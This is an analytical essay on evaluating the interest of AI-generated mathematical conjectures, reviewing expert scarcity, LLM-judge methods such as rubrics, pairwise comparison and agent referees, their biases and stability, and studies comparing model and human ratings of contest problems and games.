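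Judging whether a conjecture is interesting takes much less time than checking a long proof, but it still requires a specialist in the right area. An outsider can't tell that a conjecture follows in two lines from a lemma well known in the field, or that it restates a question people gave up on for good reasons. Finding out what is already known is also hard. Early in 2026, a group used AI to go through Erdős problems that a database listed as open and settled thirteen, eight of which already had solutions in the literature.

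Perhaps a few dozen people can review a given statement, and the amount of reviewing to be done is growing fast. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) reports that several journals, including *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, stopped evaluating new manuscripts because automated submissions had overwhelmed them. The essay compares the situation to a paradox about financial markets described by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would gather it, because nobody would earn anything by doing so. Likewise, if proofs take no effort, the incentive to prove things vanishes unless people choose which problems are worth posing.

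OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts. A specialist who spent one working day reviewing each would need more than three years, and no one person is a specialist in everything the manuscripts cover.

By the end of November, producing solutions in this volume no longer required a large company. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website that an 18-year-old engineering student in France built in three nights. Anyone with a subscription to an AI coding agent can have it work on one of the site's open problems. A few days after the launch on 26 November, the site reported 2,616 solved. Many of these came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and some of the proofs answered mistranslated questions or repeated known results. The site's front page, *57,410 open math problems, attacked by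 AI agents*, says that a proof checker, not a person, decides what counts. The checker can establish whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether the result matters. Spending even ten minutes on each of the 2,616 results to judge that would take one reader about eleven weeks of full-time work.

### Panels of one

Because specialists are this scarce, very few people tend to choose the problems. For the benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester picked 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to Erdős's questions. He chose them for their mathematical interest and difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom then tested five AI systems, with a budget of 300 dollars per problem. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 3% of the problems, and the others solved none.

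Bloom's selection could also be used outside the benchmark, to compute an AUROC for a model judge. Unlike Green's list, it comes with the rejected candidates, since the 584 problems he passed over are on the same website. The score would measure agreement with one very well-informed person, and it would not separate interest from difficulty, because he chose for both.

The comparison of human and model taste that comes closest to judging research conjectures pair by pair relied on a single expert. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has asked more people. For the pilot of *FrontierMath*, its collection of open problems, the mathematicians who contributed problems also rated how significant a solution would be, from moderately interesting to a major breakthrough. They know their problems as well as anyone, but few mathematicians offer a problem they think is dull,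 so their ratings may be biased upwards. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the significance tiers are based on the opinions of mathematicians, above all those of an editorial board, which should reduce this bias.

Averaging more experts' ratings would make the verdicts more consistent. If the ratings of two experts correlate at r, the average of k experts correlates with the average of another k at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), by the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is 0.3, an invented figure but not an absurd one given the evidence above, the correlation is 0.3 between single experts, 0.56 between averages of three, and 0.81 between averages of ten. At a notional 100 dollars an hour, ten experts who each spend an hour on a statement cost 1,000 dollars, the top of the range Leech and colleagues estimated for producing one of OpenAI's October results. A reliable opinion on whether a result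 is interesting may therefore cost as much as producing the result.

### The FAR funnel

Programs usually do most of the reading, and people review only at the end. Techno-Science describes a trial of FAR, an AI system that works this way. Users name a field, and FAR searches the literature for open questions, tries to answer them and sorts the answers. The trial was in combinatorics, the study of arrangements and other discrete structures, because FAR's developers knew that field well enough to check the output.

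| Stage | Number left | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Papers collected | 51,110 | |
| Papers related to the field | 5,245 | 10% |
| Conjectures and possible open problems found in them | 6,453 | |
| Problems that still seemed open | 4,717 | 73% |
| Answers that FAR presented as new | 1,050 | 22% |
| Answers that other AI agents accepted | 598 | 57% |
| Answers judged interesting enough for mathematicians | 77 | 13% |
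| Answers that the developers examined themselves | 15 | 19% |

All 15 were correct, though the automated searches missed that one of them had appeared a few months earlier. This is a good result for the checking agents, but the sample was small and favourable. Even if only 82% of the accepted answers were correct, a random 15 would all be correct about one time in twenty. The developers also picked the 15 they found particularly interesting, rather than a random sample.

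The funnel gives still less evidence about FAR's sense of what is interesting. Mathematicians had already done some of the judging when they chose which questions to state in their papers. Then 3,667 open problems dropped out because FAR had no new answer to them, and these probably include the deepest questions in the field. The remaining problems were selected from those FAR could solve, so they are not necessarily the most interesting ones.

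Other systems divide the work in a similar way. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a workflow that gives every problem a fixed research budget, keeps partial progress and counterexamples as well as full proofs, and directs human attention to the most promising output. Where possible, the mathematician who posed the problem assesses the answer. This is a sensible way to find a specialist, since that person knows the problem's purpose, but they may also overrate its importance.

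*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a way to filter out invalid proofs before an expert reads them. One step proposes errors in a proof, and a separate step checks whether they are real. The filter is meant to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while almost never rejecting a valid one, because an expert can still catch an invalid proof that passes but will never see a valid one that was rejected. If 100 of 1,000 proofs are valid, and the filter rejects 90% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones, the expert reads 185 proofs instead of 1,000 and misses five valid ones.

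This calculation is possible because experts can establish which proofs were valid and count the filter's mistakes. Counting the mistakes of a filter for interest requires people to read what it rejected. For FAR, that means the 521 answers that the checking agents accepted and the last stage dropped. Suppose a combinatorialist read 20 of them at random and found nothing of interest. Up to 14% of the 521 could still be interesting, since at that rate a random 20 would include no interesting answers about one time in twenty. That would be some 70 results, almost as many as the 77 that FAR kept. Reading 100 and finding nothing would lower the limit to 3%, or about 15 results. At an hour each, reading 100 answers would take a specialist two and a half weeks.

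## How a language model is made to rate a conjecture

Because specialists' time is scarce, most systems leave the first reading to a language model. Researchers can ask the model for a single-digit rating, or they can give it a written rubric, a rival conjecture for comparison, or access to a library and a computer. The meaning of a rating depends on which method they use.

### A single digit

Gangloff tells the model that it is an expert research mathematician, shows it a result from Mathlib with the name replaced by a placeholder, and asks how significant or central working mathematicians would consider the result. The model must answer with one digit, from 0 for "a routine technical lemma" to 9 for "a famous landmark theorem". In some runs the model also sees the proof, but only the version that shows the statement alone can be applied to conjectures.

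A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a digit) that could come next, and a program then draws one. Gangloff instead averages the digits, weighting each by its probability. If the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the digits 3, 4 and 5, the score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. If it gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for another statement, that one scores 4.3. A judge that reported only the most likely digit would give both statements a 4.

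Some of the probability may go to tokens that are not digits, such as the opening word of a sentence. Gangloff corrects for this by dividing by the total probability of the digits. With probabilities of 0.16, 0.40 and 0.24 on the same three digits and 0.2 on non-digit tokens, the weighted sum is 3.28, and dividing by 0.8 gives 4.1 again.

This method also removes the randomness of the draw, because Gangloff's average is the value the drawn digits would average to over a very large number of runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports an experiment in which 12 judge models scored answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times per answer. At least a fifth of the scores differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer, and ties between answers were common. But the method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.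 It also works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because the probabilities of the digits then depend on the reasoning, which changes from run to run.

An average can also hide the model's uncertainty. A model that gives probability 0.55 to the digit 0 and 0.45 to the digit 9 produces a score of 4.05, almost the same as one that puts nearly all its probability on 4. The wording of the scale is another problem for conjectures, because the top grade is for famous results and a conjecture that a program has just written can't be famous, however much attention it deserves.

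### A written rubric

A rubric sets out what the judge should look for and what each grade means. LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) wrote one for *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, a study of how models form conjectures. They had a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, summarise the material around each of 61 main theorems from 12 papers without revealing the theorem itself. Each summary had six parts, including the definitions, the objects under study and the hypotheses. The model then wrote one conjecture from all six parts, one from each set of five parts, and one from each part alone, making 13 conjectures per theorem and 793 in total.

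The judge was Google's Gemma-4-31B, which saw the generated conjecture, the material the generator had worked from, and the hidden theorem. Under the rubric, the judge should disregard motivational language and claims of importance, check whether a clear mathematical statement remains, and then mark the conjecture down if it is already known, lacks necessary hypotheses, or would probably fail on the first interesting example. Scores run from 0 to 1, with a written description for every quarter point.

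The judge is right to disregard claims of importance, because a generator can attach them to any conjecture. But its check for counterexamples is weak because the rubric rules out extensive computation. The judge tests simple cases by reasoning alone, so it will miss many false conjectures that a short computer search would refute.

The judge also compares each conjecture with the hidden theorem, which serves as a rough answer key. The rubric favours conjectures close to that theorem and often gives 0.5 to substantial ones that are very different from it. This suits a study of whether a model can recover known theorems. A new conjecture has no hidden theorem to compare with, and the scores don't show how well the judge would do without one.

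LaHue and colleagues compared the judge with one mathematician, who applied the same rubric to 15 conjectures without seeing the model's scores. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.85. On average, they differed by 0.27, slightly more than a full grade, and the model's scores were higher by 0.16. The conjectures came from an older model, o3-mini, not from the study itself, so this is only a rough check on the 793 scores.

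The same judge also scored how closely each conjecture matched the hidden theorem. This score averaged 0.607 with all six parts available. With only one part, it fell to between 0.266 and 0.457, and the objects under study were the most useful single part. Leaving out just one part made little difference. The largest drop, 0.087, came from omitting the hypotheses, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for six comparisons (p = 0.055).

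The rubric's quality score hardly changed. It averaged 0.931 with the full material and at least 0.82 with any single part, even though the conjectures were by then much further from the theorems. A filter that scores almost everything above 0.8 leaves a reader with almost as much to read as before, though perhaps nearly all of the conjectures were good.

### Two conjectures at a time

A judge that compares two conjectures doesn't have to decide what a score of 0.8 means. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) used pairwise comparisons to test the Theorem Evolution Graph, a record of how later theorems change the hypotheses or conclusions of earlier ones. For each of 30 papers, one agent (a language model that can use tools over many steps) wrote a conjecture with the help of such a graph, and another wrote one without it. The judge saw both statements,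 in the same format and at most 300 words each, and had to choose the one that would contribute more to the research community if pursued.

Model judges sometimes favour whichever option they see first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 general questions, 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the answer labelled first on 21 of the 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be due to chance.

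These figures are weaker evidence of a position effect than they seem. Yagubyan reports randomising the order between repeats, yet on half of the questions GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict at least 96% of the time. If the order really varied and the verdicts referred to positions, a judge that consistently liked one answer would have chosen the first position only about half the time. The 21 wins may therefore partly reflect a preference for one of the two models that wrote the answers. Still, Yagubyan cites several earlier studies that found a position effect, and it is easy to guard against.

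Kambhamettu and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and recorded a preference if the judge chose the same conjecture both times, and a tie otherwise. A judge that always picks the first option therefore produces only ties. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first option 72% of the time would choose the same conjecture twice in 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 40%, of pairs, and each conjecture would be equally likely to be the one chosen. The rule doesn't remove random error, since a judge that chose at random would pick the same conjecture twice half the time.

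In the study, 11 of the 90 comparisons ended in ties. A judge that ignored the content would produce ties at least half the time, so these judges were responding to something in the content.

The judges also compared each pair on six criteria, including significance, plausibility and ambition. For these comparisons, the researchers allowed ties and counted a judge's answers in the two orders as separate judgments. The position effect still cancels out, because each conjecture comes first once. But two answers from the same judge about the same pair are not independent, so the results on the criteria look more certain than they are.

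Comparisons have other drawbacks. A judge that must choose will name a winner even if the two conjectures are equally good. When Yagubyan's models scored the answers separately, the scores in a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average on a ten-point scale, although the same models often favoured one answer consistently when they had to choose. A judge will also name a winner between two dull conjectures, so a comparison can't show that either deserves attention. Comparing each of 100 conjectures with every other in both orders takes 9,900 calls to the model, while scoring each one once takes 100. Researchers can make fewer calls by comparing only some of the pairs.

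### An agent as referee

A language model that reads only the statement of a conjecture must rely on its training. It may miss a proof from last year, and it can't run a computer search for counterexamples. Kambhamettu and colleagues therefore had agents examine each conjecture before the comparison. These referee agents could search the literature, read papers, follow citations in both directions and run computations, each with a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps.

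The instructions place "the burden of proof" on the conjecture. The referee must try to show that it is false, already known, easy or routine, and must support any favourable verdict with evidence. To call a conjecture plausible, the referee has to list the special cases it checked and what it found in each. To call it new, the referee has to name the closest earlier results and explain how the conjecture goes beyond them. To call it "not easy", the referee has to attempt a proof and record where it gets stuck. Without such evidence, the referee must answer that it can't tell.

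The referee grades each objection as blocking, major or minor. An agent built on a model from another company then checks every blocking or major objection by opening the cited paper, verifying the counterexample or going through the argument. The agent may uphold the objection, reduce its severity, reject it or report that it couldn't check. A conjecture fails if a blocking objection survives, goes back for revision if the worst surviving objection is major, and otherwise passes.

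This procedure gives separate verdicts on truth, novelty, difficulty and significance, which a single score mixes together. For all but significance, the referee can usually point to something that a second agent can check. An objection that a conjecture is routine also counts as blocking, but it is largely a matter of taste, and the second agent can only judge whether the reasons hold up. For the dull variants Gangloff used, the most important question is whether a conjecture is routine, but Kambhamettu and colleagues did not test their referees on pairs that include such variants.

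The second agent checks the referee's objections for mistakes, but nobody looks for objections the referee missed. The comparison judges then see the surviving objections under each statement and are told to treat them as established facts. This probably helps explain why there were so few ties, because it is easy to choose between a conjecture with a confirmed counterexample and one without. But if the referee and the checker both misread a paper, every later judge who sees their finding is told to treat the mistake as fact.

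Refereeing a conjecture this way can cost 22.50 dollars. The three referees can spend up to 10.50 dollars in total, and if each raises two serious objections, checking all six at up to 2 dollars each can add 12 dollars. The 22.50 dollars is less than the cost of 15 minutes of an expert's time at a notional 100 dollars an hour, but more than three times the 7 dollars that the agents had for writing the conjecture.

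### Several judges at once

In the main experiment, Kambhamettu and colleagues used three models from different companies as judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A majority vote is more accurate than a single judge when the judges are better than chance and make different mistakes. If independent judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

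Language models' mistakes are correlated because models from different companies learn from much the same textbooks, surveys and papers. Every model may underrate problems in a small field that those sources rarely mention, or label a question open because the sources omit the obscure paper that settled it. Search tools only partly help, because the agents in the study all searched the same databases.

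Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging several judges' scores. If the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, averaging k judges reduces the error only as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a hypothetical ρ of 0.6, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7.

Gangloff's two judge models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, rank theorems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.895 between their scores. Each orders roughly a quarter of the pairs of marked and unmarked theorems differently from Mathlib's contributors. If these disagreements were independent, the two models would disagree with each other on about 38% of the pairs. For normally distributed scores, a rank correlation of 0.895 corresponds to disagreement on only about 14%. The models therefore mostly disagree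 with the contributors on the same pairs. The contributors may have overlooked a good theorem in some of these pairs, but either way a second model would add little information.

For their later experiments, Kambhamettu and colleagues kept only GPT-6.1 Sol as referee, because the three models had performed similarly in a pilot on ten papers. The models would also perform similarly if they shared the same errors. The researchers note that judgments of the same pair may be correlated. When they counted each paper once instead of counting all three judges' verdicts, the 95% interval for how often the panel preferred conjectures made with the graph widened from 52–73% to 47–79%, which includes an even split.

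The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving promising proofs to two or three models and asking them to find what is wrong. Idrissi finds their objections useful but does not count their agreement as independent confirmation. The same applies to conjectures. A person can check an objection, such as a counterexample or an earlier paper, without trusting the model that raised it, but three models' agreement that a conjecture is interesting gives a person nothing to check. (Researchers sometimes pool models for a different purpose, to imitate the spread of human ratings.)

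### How stable the ratings are

The best figures on repeated ratings of conjectures come from LaHue and colleagues, who rescored the conjectures from four papers, except those written from a single part. They used Gemma again with identical settings, then GPT-5-mini. They also tried GLM-5.1 for the score that measures closeness to the hidden theorem.

The table gives the correlation r and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is lower when one judge tends to score higher than another. If one judge always scores 0.3 higher than another, their r is 1 but their ICC is below 1.

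| Compared with Gemma's original scores | Score | r | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma again | Closeness to the theorem | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Gemma again | Quality | 0.840 | 0.841 |
| GPT-5-mini | Closeness to the theorem | 0.784 | 0.731 |
| GPT-5-mini | Quality | 0.568 | 0.212 |
| GLM-5.1 | Closeness to the theorem | 0.649 | 0.307 |

Gemma's scores changed a little between runs, although the researchers had set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Switching to a different model changed the scores much more, especially for quality, the broader of the two judgments. An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.212 means that a pass mark chosen for one judge does not work for the other. Agreement may be low partly because most scores were near the top, which leaves little real variation to agree about. GLM-5.1 also seems to have applied the instructions more strictly,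 marking a conjecture down for any claim absent from the hidden theorem.

Studies of other tasks found larger variation between runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three models three times each on summaries and chatbot conversations. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement; a common threshold is 0.8. On the conversations, alpha ranged from 0.265 to 0.563. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

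Turning off the random draw made the models consistent but not more accurate. When the models judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, the majority answer from three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run, while a run without random draws was slightly less accurate than the average single run. A fixed answer is still only one of the answers the model might have given. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

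In Yagubyan's repeated comparisons, an average of 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict. Many questions produced almost no reversals, but 28% had reversal rates above 20%. Recovering the majority verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability took 11 runs on average, and 15 on the most variable questions. More runs give a better estimate of the judge's usual verdict, but that verdict may still be wrong.

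Changing the prompt's wording or the model had a larger effect. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, though Yagubyan tested only ten questions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, a newer model from the same company, agreed on 76% of questions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51.

These experiments used small or older models, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which makes reversals more likely. The nearest figure for strong current models judging conjectures comes from the Theorem Evolution Graph study, where 12% of comparisons were ties, meaning that a judge changed its choice when the order changed. That is close to Yagubyan's average, although the newer judges had the referees' findings to help them.

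None of these studies tracked how a model's ratings of conjectures change from one version of the model to the next. Idrissi notes that a system may perform differently after an update or on a new subject, and recommends continued independent checks. For a ranking of conjectures, the simplest precaution is to record the exact model and prompt and to rescore the old conjectures whenever either changes. Otherwise a conjecture's rank may change only because the others were scored with a different model or prompt.

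## Models and people compared on competition problems

A stable rating is useful only if it resembles people's ratings. Mishra and colleagues tested this in a study first released in November 2025, using school contest mathematics, which people can judge without research training. Their 63 online raters had some college mathematics, and the invitation asked people to take part only if they enjoyed mathematics problems. Most of the 18 problems came from the American Mathematics Competitions, which are school contests. The researchers made variants by changing the numbers, adding or removing a step, or making the wording ambiguous. In one original, the task is to find the fewest two-digit numbers that add up to 2024, and in its variant the total is 500. The raters scored interest and difficulty on the same scale, and could interpret "interesting" however they liked.

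A second group consisted of 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. Each rated four problems from past IMO shortlists and ticked reasons for finding them interesting or dull. One problem was the same for everyone, but most of the others received only one or two ratings, so the researchers used this group's answers only to study their reasons.

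The 12 models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small 2023 model, to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025. They received nearly the same instructions as the online raters and answered repeatedly, most of them at two temperatures, 0.3 and 1.0.

### Average ratings

The models predicted people's average ratings well, with R² values from 0.48 to 0.78 compared with a split-half baseline of 0.71. The best model therefore predicted these averages about as well as a new panel half the size of the original would have.

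With only 18 problems, these figures are very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.91 for the best model and 0.11 to 0.77 for the worst. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the problems as unrelated, but eight of the problems are near-copies of another eight.

The problems may also have been easy to tell apart. They range from "What is 28 + 13?" to a system of two equations, one of which has four factors, and any sensible judge would find the first less interesting. A generator's output rarely contains anything as easy to rate as that sum.

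### The spread of ratings

Because averages hide disagreement, Mishra and colleagues also compared the full sets of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set would have to move to become the other. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap between paired ratings when both lists are sorted and paired in order, lowest with lowest.

Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 20, 80 and 80. If a model answers 50 four times, its average is right, but each answer is 30 points from the corresponding rating, so the distance is 30. Answers of 30, 30, 70 and 70 also have the right average, and their distance is 10. Answers of 35, 35, 95 and 95 have the right spread but are all 15 points too high, so their distance is 15.

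Each individual model's ratings were further from people's ratings than two random halves of the human raters were from each other. Averaged over the problems, the models were 12.4 to 21.9 points from people, while the two halves were 9.5 points apart (95% interval 7.8 to 11.5).

The target of 9.5 is lenient. Two halves of the panel differ partly because each is small, and this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. A model that reproduced the human distribution exactly and answered many times would be only about 4.8 points from the full panel.

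The models whose ratings were farthest from people's may still have judged correctly how interesting the problems were. If people's ratings of a problem follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), a model that gives the exact average every time is still 20 points away from the distribution of those ratings. One person asked the same question 35 times would not reproduce the views of 35 people either. The distance matters much more when someone wants the model to stand in for a population than when they want one sensible opinion.

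Mistral 7B was the closest single model to people and o3 was the furthest, the opposite of what their mathematical ability would suggest. Mistral 7B's lead depended on its temperature. Its distance was 12.4 at 1.0 but 19.0 at 0.3, behind both DeepSeek R1 and a larger Mistral model. Raising the temperature made its answers more varied without changing what it had learned about people, and random variation can spread out a distribution for reasons unrelated to why people disagree.

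### Pooling several models

Pooling the answers of several models as if they came from one crowd can also widen the spread. In the example above, a model that always says 30 and one that always says 70 are each 30 points from the people's answers, but their pooled answers are only 10 points away.

The best pool, made up of Mistral 7B, Mistral 24B, Mixtral 8x7B and o3, had a distance of 9.07, slightly below the distance between the two human halves. The next two pools scored 9.27 and 9.28. All three include o3, the worst model on its own, presumably because its ratings were off in a different direction from the others'. Pooling similar models helped little. GPT-5 and o3 together still had a distance of 20.6, and the average ratings of the three OpenAI models correlated with each other at 0.95.

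Twelve models can form 781 sets of two, three or four, so the best set may have come first partly by luck. To check this, Mishra and colleagues selected sets on some of the problems and measured the distance on the others. The best set changed from one split to the next, but the distance on the held-out problems stayed at about 9.13 (95% interval 7.65 to 10.61). This supports mixing different models in general more than it supports these four. The evidence would be stronger with more problems, because when a split puts a problem in one half and its variant in the other, the held-out half is less new than it appears.

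Pooling may help less with conjectures than the small distance suggests. The average distance can be small because the pooled ratings are about as spread out as people's on every problem, even if they don't show which problems are divisive. Someone sorting conjectures would want to know which ones divide a panel, because a statement that half the specialists love may deserve more attention than one they all find passable.

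### Reasons

Before rating any problems, the IMO competitors said how important each of 11 reasons generally is in making a problem interesting, on a four-point scale from "not important" to "very important". For every reason, their answers covered the whole scale. Each model answered the same questions 50 times at temperature 1.0, and most models used only one or two levels for each reason. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B matched the human distributions well.

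As with the ratings, this is partly because each model was asked 50 times, while 48 different people were asked once each. But the reasons the models chose also correlated only weakly with those people chose, which a narrow spread alone doesn't explain.

The competitors often liked problems for their solutions. Of the 11 reasons they could tick for liking a problem, five concern the solution or the ideas in it. The three they ticked most often were that the statement is simple and elegant, that the solution needs no sophisticated techniques, and that the solution is elegant. Only the first of these applies to a conjecture, which has no solution yet.

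### Interest confused with difficulty

People tend to find harder contest problems more interesting, but their ratings of interest and difficulty are only partly related (R² = 0.47). Most of the models gave each problem nearly the same rating for both.

| Rater (models at temperature 1.0) | R² between its interest and difficulty ratings |
|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 |
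| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 |
| People | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 |

The top four are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, but most of the others are not far behind. The interest ratings from o3 add almost no information beyond its difficulty ratings.

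The prompt may partly explain why the models' two ratings were close together, since each model gave both in a single reply and the first may have influenced the second. Asking for them in separate conversations would show how much. But people also gave both ratings for each problem in one sitting, and theirs were further apart.

A judge that reported only how hard people find each problem would reach an R² of 0.47 with their average interest ratings. The weakest model reached 0.48. The best reached 0.78, which is clearly better, but rating difficulty alone already earns a fair score on contest problems. Rating conjectures this way does more harm, because it favours laborious calculations over short statements with many consequences.

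The amount of reasoning a model does is a poor guide to interest. On the online raters' problems, four reasoning models wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems they rated as more interesting and for those they rated as harder. The two ratings were so close that the data can't show which one matters. On the IMO problems, the link between length and interest disappeared.

### Problems that models wrote

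The results so far concern problems that people wrote or adapted by hand. Mishra and colleagues also asked each of the 12 models to write 30 interesting contest problems at high-school level. On a map that places similar texts close together, most of the 360 generated problems fell in different regions from real contest problems.

For a pilot with human raters, the researchers started with the 90 problems written by Mistral 7B, Qwen3-235B Thinking and o3. They removed 12 invalid ones, all by Mistral 7B, and gave 24 of the rest to 30 new online raters, who did not know that models had written the problems. Each problem received 15 ratings. The raters found the problems fairly interesting, with averages of 59.4 for Mistral 7B's, 62.5 for o3's and 62.8 for Qwen's. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty.

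Models agreed poorly with people on these problems. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, correlated with people at r = 0.336 (p = 0.109), with an approximate 95% interval of −0.08 to 0.65, so the data are compatible with no relation. Even the top of that interval is below the weakest model's result on the human-written problems, where R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, or r from about 0.69 to 0.88. Because 0.336 is the best of about a dozen results, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

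Noise in the human ratings could also lower the correlation. Each problem had only 15 raters, and most problems received similar ratings. The intervals for the highest- and lowest-rated problems suggest that roughly half of the variation among the 24 averages is noise. If so, even a model that predicted every problem's true average exactly would correlate with the measured averages at only about 0.7. This explains part of the drop but probably not all of it, since the observed correlation of 0.336 is about half of 0.7.

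Models that were better at judging human-written problems were not reliably better at judging generated ones. Across the models, the two abilities correlated at −0.45 (p = 0.165). This gives no support for choosing a judge by its record on human-written problems, though the correlation is too uncertain to show that better judges of those problems are worse at judging generated ones. Anyone who tests a model on famous theorems or old contest papers and then uses it to filter a generator's output is assuming that the first ability carries over to the second.

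One likely reason is that the generated problems are a different kind of text, as the map suggests. Another is that the generators were already meant to produce interesting problems. Most of their output will therefore share the features a similar model uses to judge interest, so those features do little to distinguish one problem from another. The same would apply to conjectures from a generator told to make them interesting.

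### Contest programming, board games and chess puzzles

The closest parallel to this pilot comes from programming contests. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model write new problems by changing some conditions of existing contest problems, and write a fast solution and a slow but reliable one for each. They kept a problem only if both solutions gave the same outputs on a large set of tests. Elite competitive programmers then graded the problems.

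The judgments of o3 correlated with those of the experts at only 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty. The experts' quality ratings correlated with one another at 0.71, so noisy human ratings can't explain the result. The judgments of o3 and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.72. The two models agreed with each other about as well as the experts did, but on a different standard, so their agreement alone would have made their ratings look reliable.

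Different ideas of novelty may explain some of the gap. Zhou and colleagues observed that models mostly combine known techniques and frameworks and treat the combination as new, whereas people look for a new way of thinking. That difference would matter at least as much when judging conjectures.

Difficulty predicted the experts' quality scores better than the models' quality ratings did. The experts' scores correlated at up to 0.60 with how hard a problem was and with how much harder it was than the original, so treating difficulty as a sign of quality is partly justified in this setting. But a model's own estimates of difficulty correlated with quality at only about 0.18.

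Model judges can also prefer generated problems to human-written ones. *CHIMERA* (2026) describes a set of model-written training problems. Two models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the quality of these problems with that of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by human experts. Each trial presented one human-written problem, one by GPT-5 and one by Gemini 3 Pro in random order. On average, both judges scored the model-written problems higher. No people took part in the comparison, so it doesn't show whether those problems were better. Given the results for programming problems, experts might not agree with the models.

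Games allow larger samples than mathematics. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 121 two-player grid games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses. More than 450 people estimated how fair and how much fun each game would be without playing it, with about 20 people per question and game. The study has almost seven times as many items as the mathematics study, but it is not an independent check because the two share several authors.

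Models that reasoned before answering were generally closer to people than models that answered at once, but more capable models were not always closer. On fairness, GPT-5 was closer than o3 to the game-theoretic answers (R² of 0.82 compared with 0.71, on the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate those answers) but further from people's answers. People's own R² with the game-theoretic answers was 0.62, so a model that keeps improving at the calculation will eventually move away from people's answers. On fun, where no calculation gives the right answer, agreement with people varied between models without a clear trend.

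Collins and colleagues also looked at what six models wrote while deciding how much fun a game would be. For every model, at least 95.7% of these texts discussed how challenging the game was. Depending on the model, 47.5% to 86.2% discussed whether the game was balanced, and 48.3% to 73.8% discussed novelty. A model can mention a factor without giving it weight, but the emphasis on challenge resembles the way models rated contest problems. The models also missed some disagreements between people. For one game, people's ratings of fun had two peaks, while most models' ratings had only one.

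Chess websites can collect much more data than questionnaires can. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes testing a model on 5,000 puzzles from Lichess. The site treats each attempt as a match between the player and the puzzle, and the puzzle's rating after many matches measures its difficulty. Users separately label how interesting puzzles are. With both labels for thousands of puzzles, researchers can test whether a model's interest scores predict anything beyond difficulty. Open conjectures have no comparable record, because few people attempt any given one and hardly any of them succeed.

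### From contest problems to conjectures

A contest problem has a known answer and is meant to entertain or train the person solving it, whereas a conjecture may be interesting because of what would follow from it. On the list of reasons given to the IMO competitors, only connections to other areas of mathematics and ideas that are useful elsewhere come close to this kind of interest. A model's agreement with people about contest problems may therefore be a poor guide to its agreement with them about conjectures, which could be higher or lower. For example, a model that knows the research literature could be better at recognising a conjecture's consequences than at guessing what amuses an online rater.

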